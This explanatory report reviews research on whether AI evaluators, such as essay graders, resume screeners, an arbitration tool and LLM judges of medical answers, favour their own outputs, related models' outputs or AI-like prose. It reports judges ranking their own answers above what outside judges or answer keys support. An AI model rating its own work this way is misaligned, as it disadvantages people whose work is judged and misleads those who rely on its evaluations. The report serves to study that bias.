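# Do AI evaluators favor people and work that resemble themselves?

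## What AI evaluators do, and what it means to resemble one

An AI evaluator is an AI model whose score, ranking or choice affects what happens to a person or piece of work. Schools use AI evaluators on essays, employers use them on job applications, and an American arbitration body offers one for construction disputes. Most of the research concerns large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A language model that scores or compares answers is called an AI judge, as distinct from a court judge, who is a person.

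Language models also write some of the text that AI evaluators read. Job applicants use them to draft resumes and employers use them to screen resumes, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes a similar overlap in social media moderation and academic peer review. An evaluator may therefore judge text that it wrote itself, or text very similar to its own. The worry is that it favors text because of this similarity, which would disadvantage people who write or speak differently.

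### Graders, screeners and adjudicators

A grader marks work. Secondary schools and junior colleges in Singapore can now use Markly, an education ministry tool, on geography essays, and some secondary schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies, as Tushara reported in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026). An English teacher in the pilot first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could pick up his marking style. Markly then comments on content and flags language errors, and teachers edit or reject its comments before pupils see them. It can also give grades, but the teacher Tushara profiled leaves that function off and grades the finished work without AI. In New Jersey, by contrast, an automated system was the only scorer of about 90 percent of student essays on the state's tests in one recent year, according to Government Technology.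 Automated essay scoring is older than language models, though, so that system may not be one.

AI screening tools sort job applicants before anyone meets them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on this practice from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, appeared on 31 March 2026 and covers tools that sift and rank CVs, score candidates and draw up shortlists, according to Carter (2026), writing for the law firm Kingsley Napley. The report's main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely partly on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In a US poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells resume tools, 35 percent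 reported using AI to screen or rank applications, as Bramwell writes in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.

Some automatic rejections fall outside the subject. A form that turns away anyone who answers "no" to a question about the right to work applies a fixed rule, and the ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* does not count the outcome as a decision. Resemblance also can't affect the outcome, because the rule ignores how the applicant writes.

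An adjudicator helps to settle a dispute. The current example is the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, which both sides must agree to use. They submit their arguments and evidence, the system summarizes the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then drafts an analysis of the key issues and a proposed award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the draft award or the analysis behind it, so if the draft favored the better-written submission, only the arbitrator could notice.

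According to the American Arbitration Association's launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool was trained on the Association's past construction awards and expert-labeled examples. It takes two-party construction cases decided on documents alone, with claims up to $25,000 according to the National Law Review. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not produced an award as of March 2026. No witnesses appear in these cases, so the system evaluates only written material. Quinn Emanuel lists witness credibility as one of the open problems if the Association extends the tool to other disputes.

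### How a language model gives a verdict

An AI judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. Its prompt contains instructions, usually including a rubric (a list of qualities to look for), and the work to be judged. The model responds with a score, a ranking or the letter of the item it selects, and ordinary software extracts the result. Because the model draws each piece of text from a set of probabilities, the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second run.

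The simplest verdict is a score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models rate story plans, each a set of 20 ingredients that one of the ten had picked from a common stock of 200. Each judge scored originality, coherence and two other qualities in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and added a justification of two or three sentences, repeating this three times per plan to average out chance variation. Scores of this kind depend heavily on how strict the judge is. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the other models' plans an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave nearly the same plans an average of 6.02. Some judges also give most items similar scores. Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick each put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two adjacent numbers.

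Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of strictness. The judge must pick the better of two items, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can give the same answer. But the pick doesn't show how much better the judge found the chosen item. A judge that finds one kind of resume slightly better in every pair will choose that kind every time, so a preference too slight to change a score by one point can decide a whole series of close comparisons.

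A ranking can come from sorting scores, from a prompt that asks for an ordered list, or from many pairwise comparisons. No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, uses pairwise comparisons with its AI judges. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a single scale. In the simplest such model, each essay has a strength *s*, and the probability that essay *i* beats essay *j* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), so an essay twice as strong as another should win two contests in three. Any preference the judge has that is unrelated to the writing also affects the estimated strengths. A judge that in effect multiplies the strength of AI-written essays by 1.5 will choose them in 60 percent of contests against human-written essays that are otherwise equal.

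### Four kinds of resemblance

Text resembles an AI judge most closely when the judge wrote it. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than other output, whether or not the output deserves it. The next closest resemblance is to text by a related model, one from the same developer or lineage. Family preference means that a judge rates such text higher than its quality explains. AI-over-human preference means that a judge chooses AI-written text over human-written text about the same thing, whichever model wrote it.

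In the fourth kind, a person writes, speaks or behaves like an AI model without having used one. Examples are an applicant whose unaided prose is even and well signposted, or a witness who answers in complete, orderly paragraphs. If AI evaluators reward that manner, banning AI-written submissions would not remove these people's advantage.

Most measurements concern text by the same model, a related model, or AI models in general, because an experimenter can have a model write a thousand summaries and know which ones it wrote. Similarity between a person and a model is harder to measure because it is a matter of degree, with no agreed scale. The categories of text also overlap. When a judge prefers its own summary to a human's, that result alone doesn't show whether the preference arose because the summary was its own or because an AI wrote it. Separating these explanations requires also comparing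 the judge's text with another model's, and Xu and colleagues made both comparisons.

### When a preference is a bias

Suppose a bookkeeper applies to a building firm. Her summary reads, "Bookkeeper, nine years with two building firms. I do payroll, tax returns and month-end, and I'm good with Excel." An AI model, working from the same job history, writes, "Detail-oriented bookkeeper with nine years of experience in the construction sector, skilled in payroll, tax filing and month-end close, and proficient in Excel." An AI judge reads her summary first and the model's second, and picks the model's.

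The judge may have picked the second summary for reasons other than likeness. Perhaps that summary is better, and a human recruiter would also have chosen it because it reads more smoothly. In a study by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 rated its own story plans more than a point above the others, the largest gap of the ten judges, but nearly all the other judges also placed Kimi's plans among the best. Or perhaps the judge could not tell the two summaries apart in quality and picked almost at random, in which case it would choose the AI text about half the time without preferring it. Position or length may also have swayed the judge, since the winning summary came second and is a few words longer. That summary also describes the bookkeeper as "detail-oriented", a claim the bookkeeper never made, and a judge that takes such claims at face value would count it in the summary's favor.

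Other explanations do involve likeness. The judge may recognize the second summary as its own writing, an ability researchers call self-recognition. The wording may be predictable to the judge (researchers call this low perplexity), and predictable text may score higher. The judge may favor the general style of AI prose. Or the prompt may have named the author, which is why careful tests hide the source.

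Bias, then, is preference beyond what quality explains. Xu and colleagues put the distinction into two formulas, which they adapted from research on discrimination by algorithms. The first is the raw gap:

P(chosen | own text) − P(chosen | other text)

This is the rate at which the judge selects its own text, minus the rate at which it selects the alternative. The second formula looks only at texts that deserved to win:

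P(chosen | own text, and better) − P(chosen | other text, and better)

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs like the bookkeeper's, each with one of its own summaries. Human readers consider the AI summary better in 70 pairs and the human summary better in 30. If the judge agrees with the readers 90 percent of the time in both groups, it picks the AI summary in 63 of the 70 pairs and the human summary in 27 of the 30. Overall, it picks the AI summary 66 times and the human summary 34 times. The raw gap is 32 percentage points, but the second formula gives a bias of zero because the judge is equally accurate in both groups. A second judge also gets 63 of the 70 right but picks the better human summary in only 15 of the 30, so applicants who wrote the better summary themselves lose half the time. Its raw gap is 56 points, and the second formula gives a bias of 40 points (90 percent minus 50 percent).

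Any estimate of this bias depends on how the quality of the texts is judged. One method is to ask human readers who don't know the source, but they disagree with one another and may themselves be swayed by polish. Another is to measure features of the text, such as word length or the use of pronouns, and adjust for them statistically. But some of those features are part of what makes prose look AI-written, so adjusting for them may remove some of the resemblance along with the quality and understate the bias. If the adjustment misses a real difference in quality, it will overstate the bias. Nobody has a measure of quality that avoids both problems, and this explains a good part of the disagreement over AI judges.

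### Position and length

Two rival explanations are easier to deal with. One is position bias, the tendency to favor an item for its place in the list, which Chae and colleagues count among the most thoroughly studied faults of AI judges. The usual control is to randomize the order. Suppose a judge picks whichever summary comes second in 10 close pairs out of 100. If the AI summary always comes second, it gets ten undeserved wins; if the order is shuffled, each side gets about five. Shuffling protects an average over thousands of pairs, but it doesn't help the bookkeeper, whose summary came first the one time it mattered. A stricter method runs every pair in both orders and accepts only verdicts that agree, which takes twice as many judgments. Order can also matter in scoring, and Chae and colleagues shuffled both the ingredients of each plan and the items of the rubric.

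Length bias is the tendency to favor an item because it is long. The usual control is a word limit. Xu and colleagues told each model to keep its summaries between 32 and 84 words, the range that holds the middle half of the human-written ones. This limit keeps the AI summaries to ordinary lengths, but the two summaries in a pair can still differ in length, because a quarter of the human ones had 32 words or fewer and the shortest had three. The researchers therefore also adjusted for word count in their analysis.

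Length is a difficult measure to interpret because it is sometimes a fair sign of quality. A longer summary may contain more facts, and a child who writes more has often written better. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who run No More Marking, point out that an AI judge could be perfectly consistent while measuring only an essay's length, and that teachers would then, in time, teach pupils to be long-winded. They doubt that their own judges do this. By the company's figures, its AI judges agree with human judges on which of two pieces of creative writing is better 82 to 83 percent of the time, while two humans agree about 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the AI judges respond to much of what people value in children's writing, but it doesn't show how they would judge an essay written by a language model.

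Researchers offer three explanations for any gap in favor of AI text that remains after controlling for order and length. The first is that AI judges score their own work higher because it is theirs. The second is that the gap mostly reflects better work, or errors by judges that cannot reliably tell good work from bad. The third is that judges score familiar text higher whoever wrote it, and their own text is the most familiar to them. This report compares AI judges with human evaluators, who read too much into demeanor (how a person looks and sounds while speaking) and sometimes favor people like themselves.

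## The case that AI judges favor their own work

If an AI judge favors its own answers because it wrote them, it will rate them higher than other judges do, regardless of their quality. This can happen without the model intending it or recognizing the answers as its own. Researchers suspected this bias soon after they began using language models as judges, but their early measurements could not separate it from differences in the quality of the answers.

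### An early suspicion

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether language models could replace people in comparing chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers also asked whether AI judges favor their own answers, and borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for this tendency. They compared six models' win rates under AI judges and human judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10 percent higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25 percent higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models.

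Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and differences too small, to say whether the bias existed. They also explained that a controlled experiment would be hard, because rewriting an answer in another model's style to see whether the verdict changes tends to change the answer's quality too. Later researchers avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge.

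### AI text against human text

AI judges showed a much larger preference when the competing text was human. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human description to a list of plain facts, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, they worked from the full text minus the abstract. The prompt included an instruction to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise the models wrote two to three times as much.

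The same five models then served as judges. Each saw two descriptions of one item, in both orders, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. To account for differences in quality, the researchers also showed the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, without saying who wrote each one. They counted as bias only how much more often the AI judges chose AI text than the research assistants did. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI description.

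| Item described | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: AI judges | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People mostly preferred the human-written product descriptions, while AI judges preferred the AI-written ones. On abstracts and GPT-4's film summaries, people also leaned toward the AI text or nearly did, but AI judges chose it 11 to 17 points more often. There was no gap between people and AI judges on GPT-3.5's film summaries. The film results are the hardest to interpret because the models wrote those summaries from the title and year alone, so the AI and human summaries of a film may differ in content as well as style.

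Position bias probably hides some of the preference for AI text. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, picked the first product about 73 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first item in 80 percent of cases, whoever wrote it, and picks the AI text in 90 percent of the rest. Across both orders of every pair, that judge would pick the AI text only 58 percent of the time.

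Yu (2025) objected in a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the human texts might be less polished and that the judges might be responding to style instead of authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals often write product descriptions, that academics work hard on their abstracts, and that the research assistants did not share the judges' preference. They accepted that the judges may be reacting to characteristic AI prose, but argued that this is still a mistake, because the way a description is written is poor evidence that the product is good. That seems right for products but is less clear for abstracts, where good writing is part of the work. Both sides agreed that more human readers are needed, and six per kind of item is a small sample for judging what people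 prefer.

These experiments are much better evidence of AI-over-human preference than of self-preference. Each judge read text by all five models, so the same data can show whether it liked its own best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, ran that test on the original counts, using the model

share choosing AI text = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the judge + own-model premium

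where the premium applies only when writer and judge are the same model. In a complete grid of writers and judges, the premium is the average share in the own-model cells minus the average share in all the others. On products these were 78.8 and 77.5 percent. Over all three kinds of item the premium was 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 120 possible ways of reassigning the judges' identities produced one at least as large. The data had a 97 percent chance of revealing a premium of five points, so a large one is unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the counts are public.

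The five judges, the newest of which date from 2024, thus all favored AI prose, and whether they had written it themselves made little or no difference. Testing whether AI judges favor their own work in particular requires newer models and a task on which they compete with each other.

### Eight models judge the same answers

The best evidence for self-preference in the strict sense comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. Every model answered the same 620 questions, which practicing American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online platform for clinical questions. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, including its own, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical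 utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst on overall clinical judgment. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

The researchers' main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank an answer receives from its author with the ranks it receives from everyone else:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

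Rank 1 is the best, so a positive bias means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did on average. Suppose the outside judges rank an answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, which averages to 5th. If the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd, the bias on that question is three places. All the judges compare the same answer with the same seven competitors, so a model doesn't get a positive bias just for writing a good answer. The bias is zero whenever every judge gives the answer the same rank, whether that is first or last.

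All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The smallest bias was 0.32 places and the largest, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 2.94. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them at about 4.7. A hospital choosing among the eight models would therefore see Sol near the top of the list if it used Sol as the judge, and slightly below the middle if it used the other seven. The two judges with the largest bias were both from OpenAI, whose models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, according to a review cited by Ansari and colleagues.

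### Three measures that disagree

Ansari and colleagues also calculated two simpler measures. Answer Score Bias is the score a judge gives its own answer, averaged over the five criteria, minus the average score the outside judges give that answer. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The three measures give quite different results for the same judges.

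| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
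| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

A judge's win rate for its own answers reflects both its bias and the quality of those answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competitors, but the outside judges also put Opus first, so its high win rate doesn't show favoritism by itself. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and ranked them low, so their win rates suggest no favoritism. Yet both placed their own answers higher than the outside judges did.

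The score bias depends on how strictly a judge marks. GPT-5.6 Terra appears hard on itself by this measure because it gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5 on average, while the other judges gave them about 4.4. But Terra ranked them above nearly 94 percent of competing answers, presumably because it marked those at least as severely. Ranks and pairwise choices avoid this problem.

Rank bias also has a weakness, because a judge can't raise an answer above first place. The outside judges ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could have shown a bias of at most about one place, and it showed 0.97. It comes fourth in the table even though it moved its answers up almost as far as they could go. The figures are therefore good evidence that a bias exists, but a poor guide to which judge is the most biased.

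Win rates have misled researchers outside medicine too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of each other's answers to 194 general prompts. No judge saw its own output, so the experiment measured family preference. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge seemed to favor Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge seemed to favor no family. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and across the four families this measure had a 0.95 correlation with answer quality. The researchers then compared different judges on the same family's answers, which is the method behind Answer Rank Bias. This time all four families showed a preference for their own answers, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6.

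### Names, rubrics and conversations

Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging on 200 of the questions after labeling every answer with its author's name. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If the judges favored their own answers out of something like loyalty, the bias should have grown when they could see which answers were theirs. The result shows that a label adds nothing to whatever the judges pick up from the text, but they may still recognize their own writing.

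The bias remained, at 1.26 places, when the researchers removed the rubric's five criteria, which might have rewarded certain styles, and asked only for a ranking by overall quality on a random 100 questions. Adjusting for the order of the answers left the main figure unchanged. Medical specialty also made little difference. The bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could easily be due to chance.

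Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Within a question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. All the judges ranked the same answers, so length alone can't produce a rank bias, but a bias could arise if a model both wrote long answers and rewarded length more than the other judges did. The evidence on this is mixed. Judges favored their own clinical answers less when those answers were longer than usual, but favored their own conversations more when those were longer.

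Those conversations were 200 simulated consultations. Each of the eight models played the physician, and another model, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient from a script based on published teaching cases. The judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places at every length, about half the bias for single answers. All 32 combinations of judge and length gave a positive estimate, although three were too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller effect suggests that the size of the bias depends a good deal on the task, so a figure from one kind of document may not apply to another.

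Some of the bias of the two Qwen judges could be random error. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers 4.5th on average. The outside judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's clinical answers at about 7th, so a random judge in its position would have shown a bias of 2.5 places without favoring its own work. But error pulls answers toward the middle of the list, so it would lower the rank of good work. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first overall after two turns, and it still placed them 0.62 places higher than the other judges did. By eight turns they had fallen to last, and the bias was 0.41 places. Error also can't explain the bias of the GPT judges or Opus, which raised answers that already ranked in the middle or near the top.

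### Judges of images

The pattern also appears when models judge image captions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models that read images as well as text. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

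To separate preference from quality, the researchers put each judge's average scores on a common scale, so that leniency no longer mattered. They then did the same for the scores each captioner received, so that writing good captions no longer mattered. The resulting score measures how far a judge's opinion of a given captioner departs from the other judges' opinion, in standard deviations. In both conditions, all twelve judges scored their own captions above what the panel's scores would predict. With reference captions, GPT-4o's result was fairly low, at 0.55, while InternVL2.5-8B's was 3.02, close to the maximum the method allows with twelve judges. The exact sizes can depend heavily on one judge. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when the researchers left out a single judge that had rated its captions very low.

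Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption for one photograph described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the judges scored it lower than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found, in a smaller comparison of three models, that judges of this kind tend to score their own responses higher. Koyama and colleagues tested only captions, which are short, so their result extends the finding to a new kind of judge but provides little evidence about longer work.

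### A bias or a consistent taste

Comparing a judge with a panel can't distinguish favoritism toward its own work from a difference in taste, even with more questions and more judges. Suppose one model strongly prefers medical answers that open with a single firm recommendation, while the other seven prefer a list of options. That model will write firm answers and rank firm answers first, so it will show a large Answer Rank Bias even if it would rank an identical answer by a competitor just as high. If physicians also prefer a firm recommendation, the model is right and the panel is wrong. Answer Rank Bias measures how much higher a judge ranks its own answers than the panel does, so it can't identify whose ranking is mistaken.

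The family results suggest that the bias comes from taste. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's judgment of its own answer and so does not isolate the effect on its sibling. Combining it with the 1.22-place bias they found toward a model's own answers gives a rough estimate. If every judge and answer counts equally, a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher. On that estimate, most of a model's preference for its own answers extends to its sibling's. Models from one developer share much of their training, so they could easily share a way of writing and a view of what makes an answer good.

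The two readings imply different outcomes for people whose work an AI evaluator judges. If judges favor only what they wrote, a physician who writes her own notes is at a disadvantage against the model's text no matter how she writes, but if judges have a consistent taste, her disadvantage depends on how much her prose differs from theirs.

Only a standard from outside the panel can settle whether the judges' taste is good. For the medical answers, that standard would be the opinion of physicians who don't know who wrote each answer, but their review was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues wrote. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may prefer their own answers because those answers are clinically better. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged it once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary on a second run.

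Other medical research gives reason not to substitute the outside judges for physicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight AI judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and no judge matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each agreed with them 30 percent of the time or less. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 items. A panel of AI judges can therefore be wrong even when its members agree, so a judge that disagrees with the panel may be right.

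Awuni and colleagues included a modest human check. Two graduate-level researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them and reached the same verdict on 266. Adjusting for those verdicts did not reduce the family preference, so it is unlikely that the judges were simply seeing quality that other judges had missed. But the two researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

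Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran a stricter test in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that leave no room for taste. They gave twelve judges checklists on which a computer program could verify every item. Some came from writing tasks with instructions such as "no commas", and others were tests that a piece of code either passes or fails. They looked only at items that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. They then divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by the rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 15 percent of its own failed items and 10 percent of unrelated models' failed items, the ratio is 1.5.

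On the coding tests, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. Results were weaker on the writing tasks, where eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1 but only two reliably so. Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by people, using a majority vote of five AI judges as a substitute for ground truth. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a group of judges, but four of the twelve judges were reliably harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. Self-preference is therefore common, but the Stanford study's uniform result does not hold for every set of medical questions.

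GPT-5's ratio of 20 could reflect favoritism or a blind spot. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges on code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes fell mostly on its own programs. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks the code, just as a model that mistakenly sees beehives in a photograph may see them again when it scores the caption. It then misses its own errors but catches the different errors that other models make.

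## The case that the preference is mostly better work or judging error

AI judges often choose their own answers, but researchers who doubt that this is favoritism offer two other explanations. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. And a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it would choose a wrong answer about as often if another model had written it. If these explanations hold, the remedy is a more capable judge, and hiding or disguising who wrote the text would achieve little.

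### Earned and unearned self-preference

The claim about better work is easiest to test on questions with an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested eleven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 500 competition mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and a set of short programming tasks. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last part of each model's name gives this count (72B means 72 billion). After answering the questions, each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models and, for each pair, chose one answer or declared a tie.

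The researchers call self-preference "legitimate" when a judge chooses its own answer and that answer is the better one, and "harmful" when it is the worse one. The table shows four judges' results on the mathematics problems, averaged over the seven rivals. The last two columns cover only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Was right when it chose its own answer | Chose its own answer when that answer was wrong |
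|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.6% | 90.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Of all the judges, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers most often, and it was nearly always right to do so. But when its answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. Both can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge and its rival give different answers to 100 problems, and the judge is right on 95 and the rival on the other five. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, 96 percent of those choices are right, but it still chose the wrong answer on 80 percent of the five it got wrong.

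The 86 percent figure depends on few cases. It gives all seven rivals equal weight, and five of them were weak models that seldom solved a problem Qwen2.5-72B had missed. The rate was 100 percent against each of those five, but 53 percent against GPT-4o and 50 percent against Mistral-Small, the two strongest rivals. The same judge's average rate was 74 percent on the knowledge questions and 63 percent on the programming tasks.

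A strong judge that chooses its own answer is therefore usually right, at least on questions with a right answer. More capable models were also more accurate judges. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right answer in 92 percent of the mathematics pairs and Qwen2.5-3B in 54 percent, little better than chance. But a person competing with the model loses unfairly only when their work is better, and those are the cases in the last column, where the strongest judge did worst.

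### Outside judges as the standard of quality

Resumes and essays have no answer key. For work of this kind, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the verdicts of other AI judges as the standard:

DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the outside judges give the same answers

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, the researchers' name for the standard. Their gold judge was the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which belonged to the model families being tested. The judges evaluated answers to 500 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. The researchers repeated the work on translations and on questions that invite false answers.

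Whether a model appears to favor itself can depend on whose ratings its own are compared with. Qwen2.5-72B, judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, gave itself a win rate of 52.3 percent. The outside judges gave Qwen 54.5 percent, so it rated itself slightly lower than they did. Qwen would appear to favor itself if its rating were compared only with Llama's, which was 50.0 percent for the same pairs.

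Chen and colleagues also paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers concluded that larger models are fairer judges of their own work and recommended using them.

We can't tell whether scores as small as 2.1 reflect bias, because the outside judges used as the standard differed from human annotators by more than that. When the annotators compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, they gave the larger model a win rate of 63 percent, while the outside judges gave it 66 percent. The two groups agreed on 74 of the pairs, compared with about 54 expected by chance.

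The DBG score also shrinks when one model is much stronger than the other. A judge that in effect multiplies the strength of its own answers by 1.5 has a DBG score of 10 when the two models are equally good, because its answers win 60 percent of the time instead of 50. If its answers should win 90 percent of the time, the same inflation raises their win rate only to 93 percent, a score of 3.

### Guessing can look like favoritism

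The theory behind the DBG score treats a verdict as the sum of the answers' quality and the judge's bias. It doesn't account for a judge that can't tell which answer is better. Suppose the outside judges give a weak model's answers a win rate of 8 percent. If that model judges by guessing, it will choose its own answers half the time, and its DBG score will be 42 points without any favoritism. The smallest Qwen model's score is almost exactly this.

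Error has the opposite effect on a strong model, because it takes away wins the model deserved. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and its own answer is better in 60 and worse in 40. It wrongly chooses its own answer in 16 of the 40 and wrongly rejects it in 15 of the 60. It gets 61 wins when it deserved 60, so its DBG score is 1, even though it chose its own answer in 40 percent of the cases it should have lost. A judge can therefore score near zero despite a good deal of unearned self-preference.

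Looking only at the cases a judge should have lost avoids this cancellation, but guessing affects those cases most. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a student who couldn't solve a problem and then sees it again on a multiple-choice exam. The student may guess or rely on superficial cues. If the student's earlier wrong answer is among the options, choosing it is weak evidence of pride unless the student would choose someone else's wrong answer less often.

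### The test with stand-in answers

Roytburg and colleagues built their test around that comparison. They begin with a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. An answer key decides which was worse where there is one, and outside judges decide elsewhere. The judge compares its own answer with the reference, once in each order, and the researchers record the average probability that it votes for its own. Next, they look for a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference. This answer is the stand-in. The judge compares the stand-in with the same reference, and the researchers subtract:

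surplus = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing the stand-in

If several models failed the question, the researchers average over them. Because the question and the reference stay the same, a judge that is merely error-prone should treat both worse answers alike, so the surplus should be about zero. They then average the surplus over all the questions the judge failed and test whether it is reliably above zero. They applied the method to four earlier self-preference experiments, covering 16 models and nine sets of questions.

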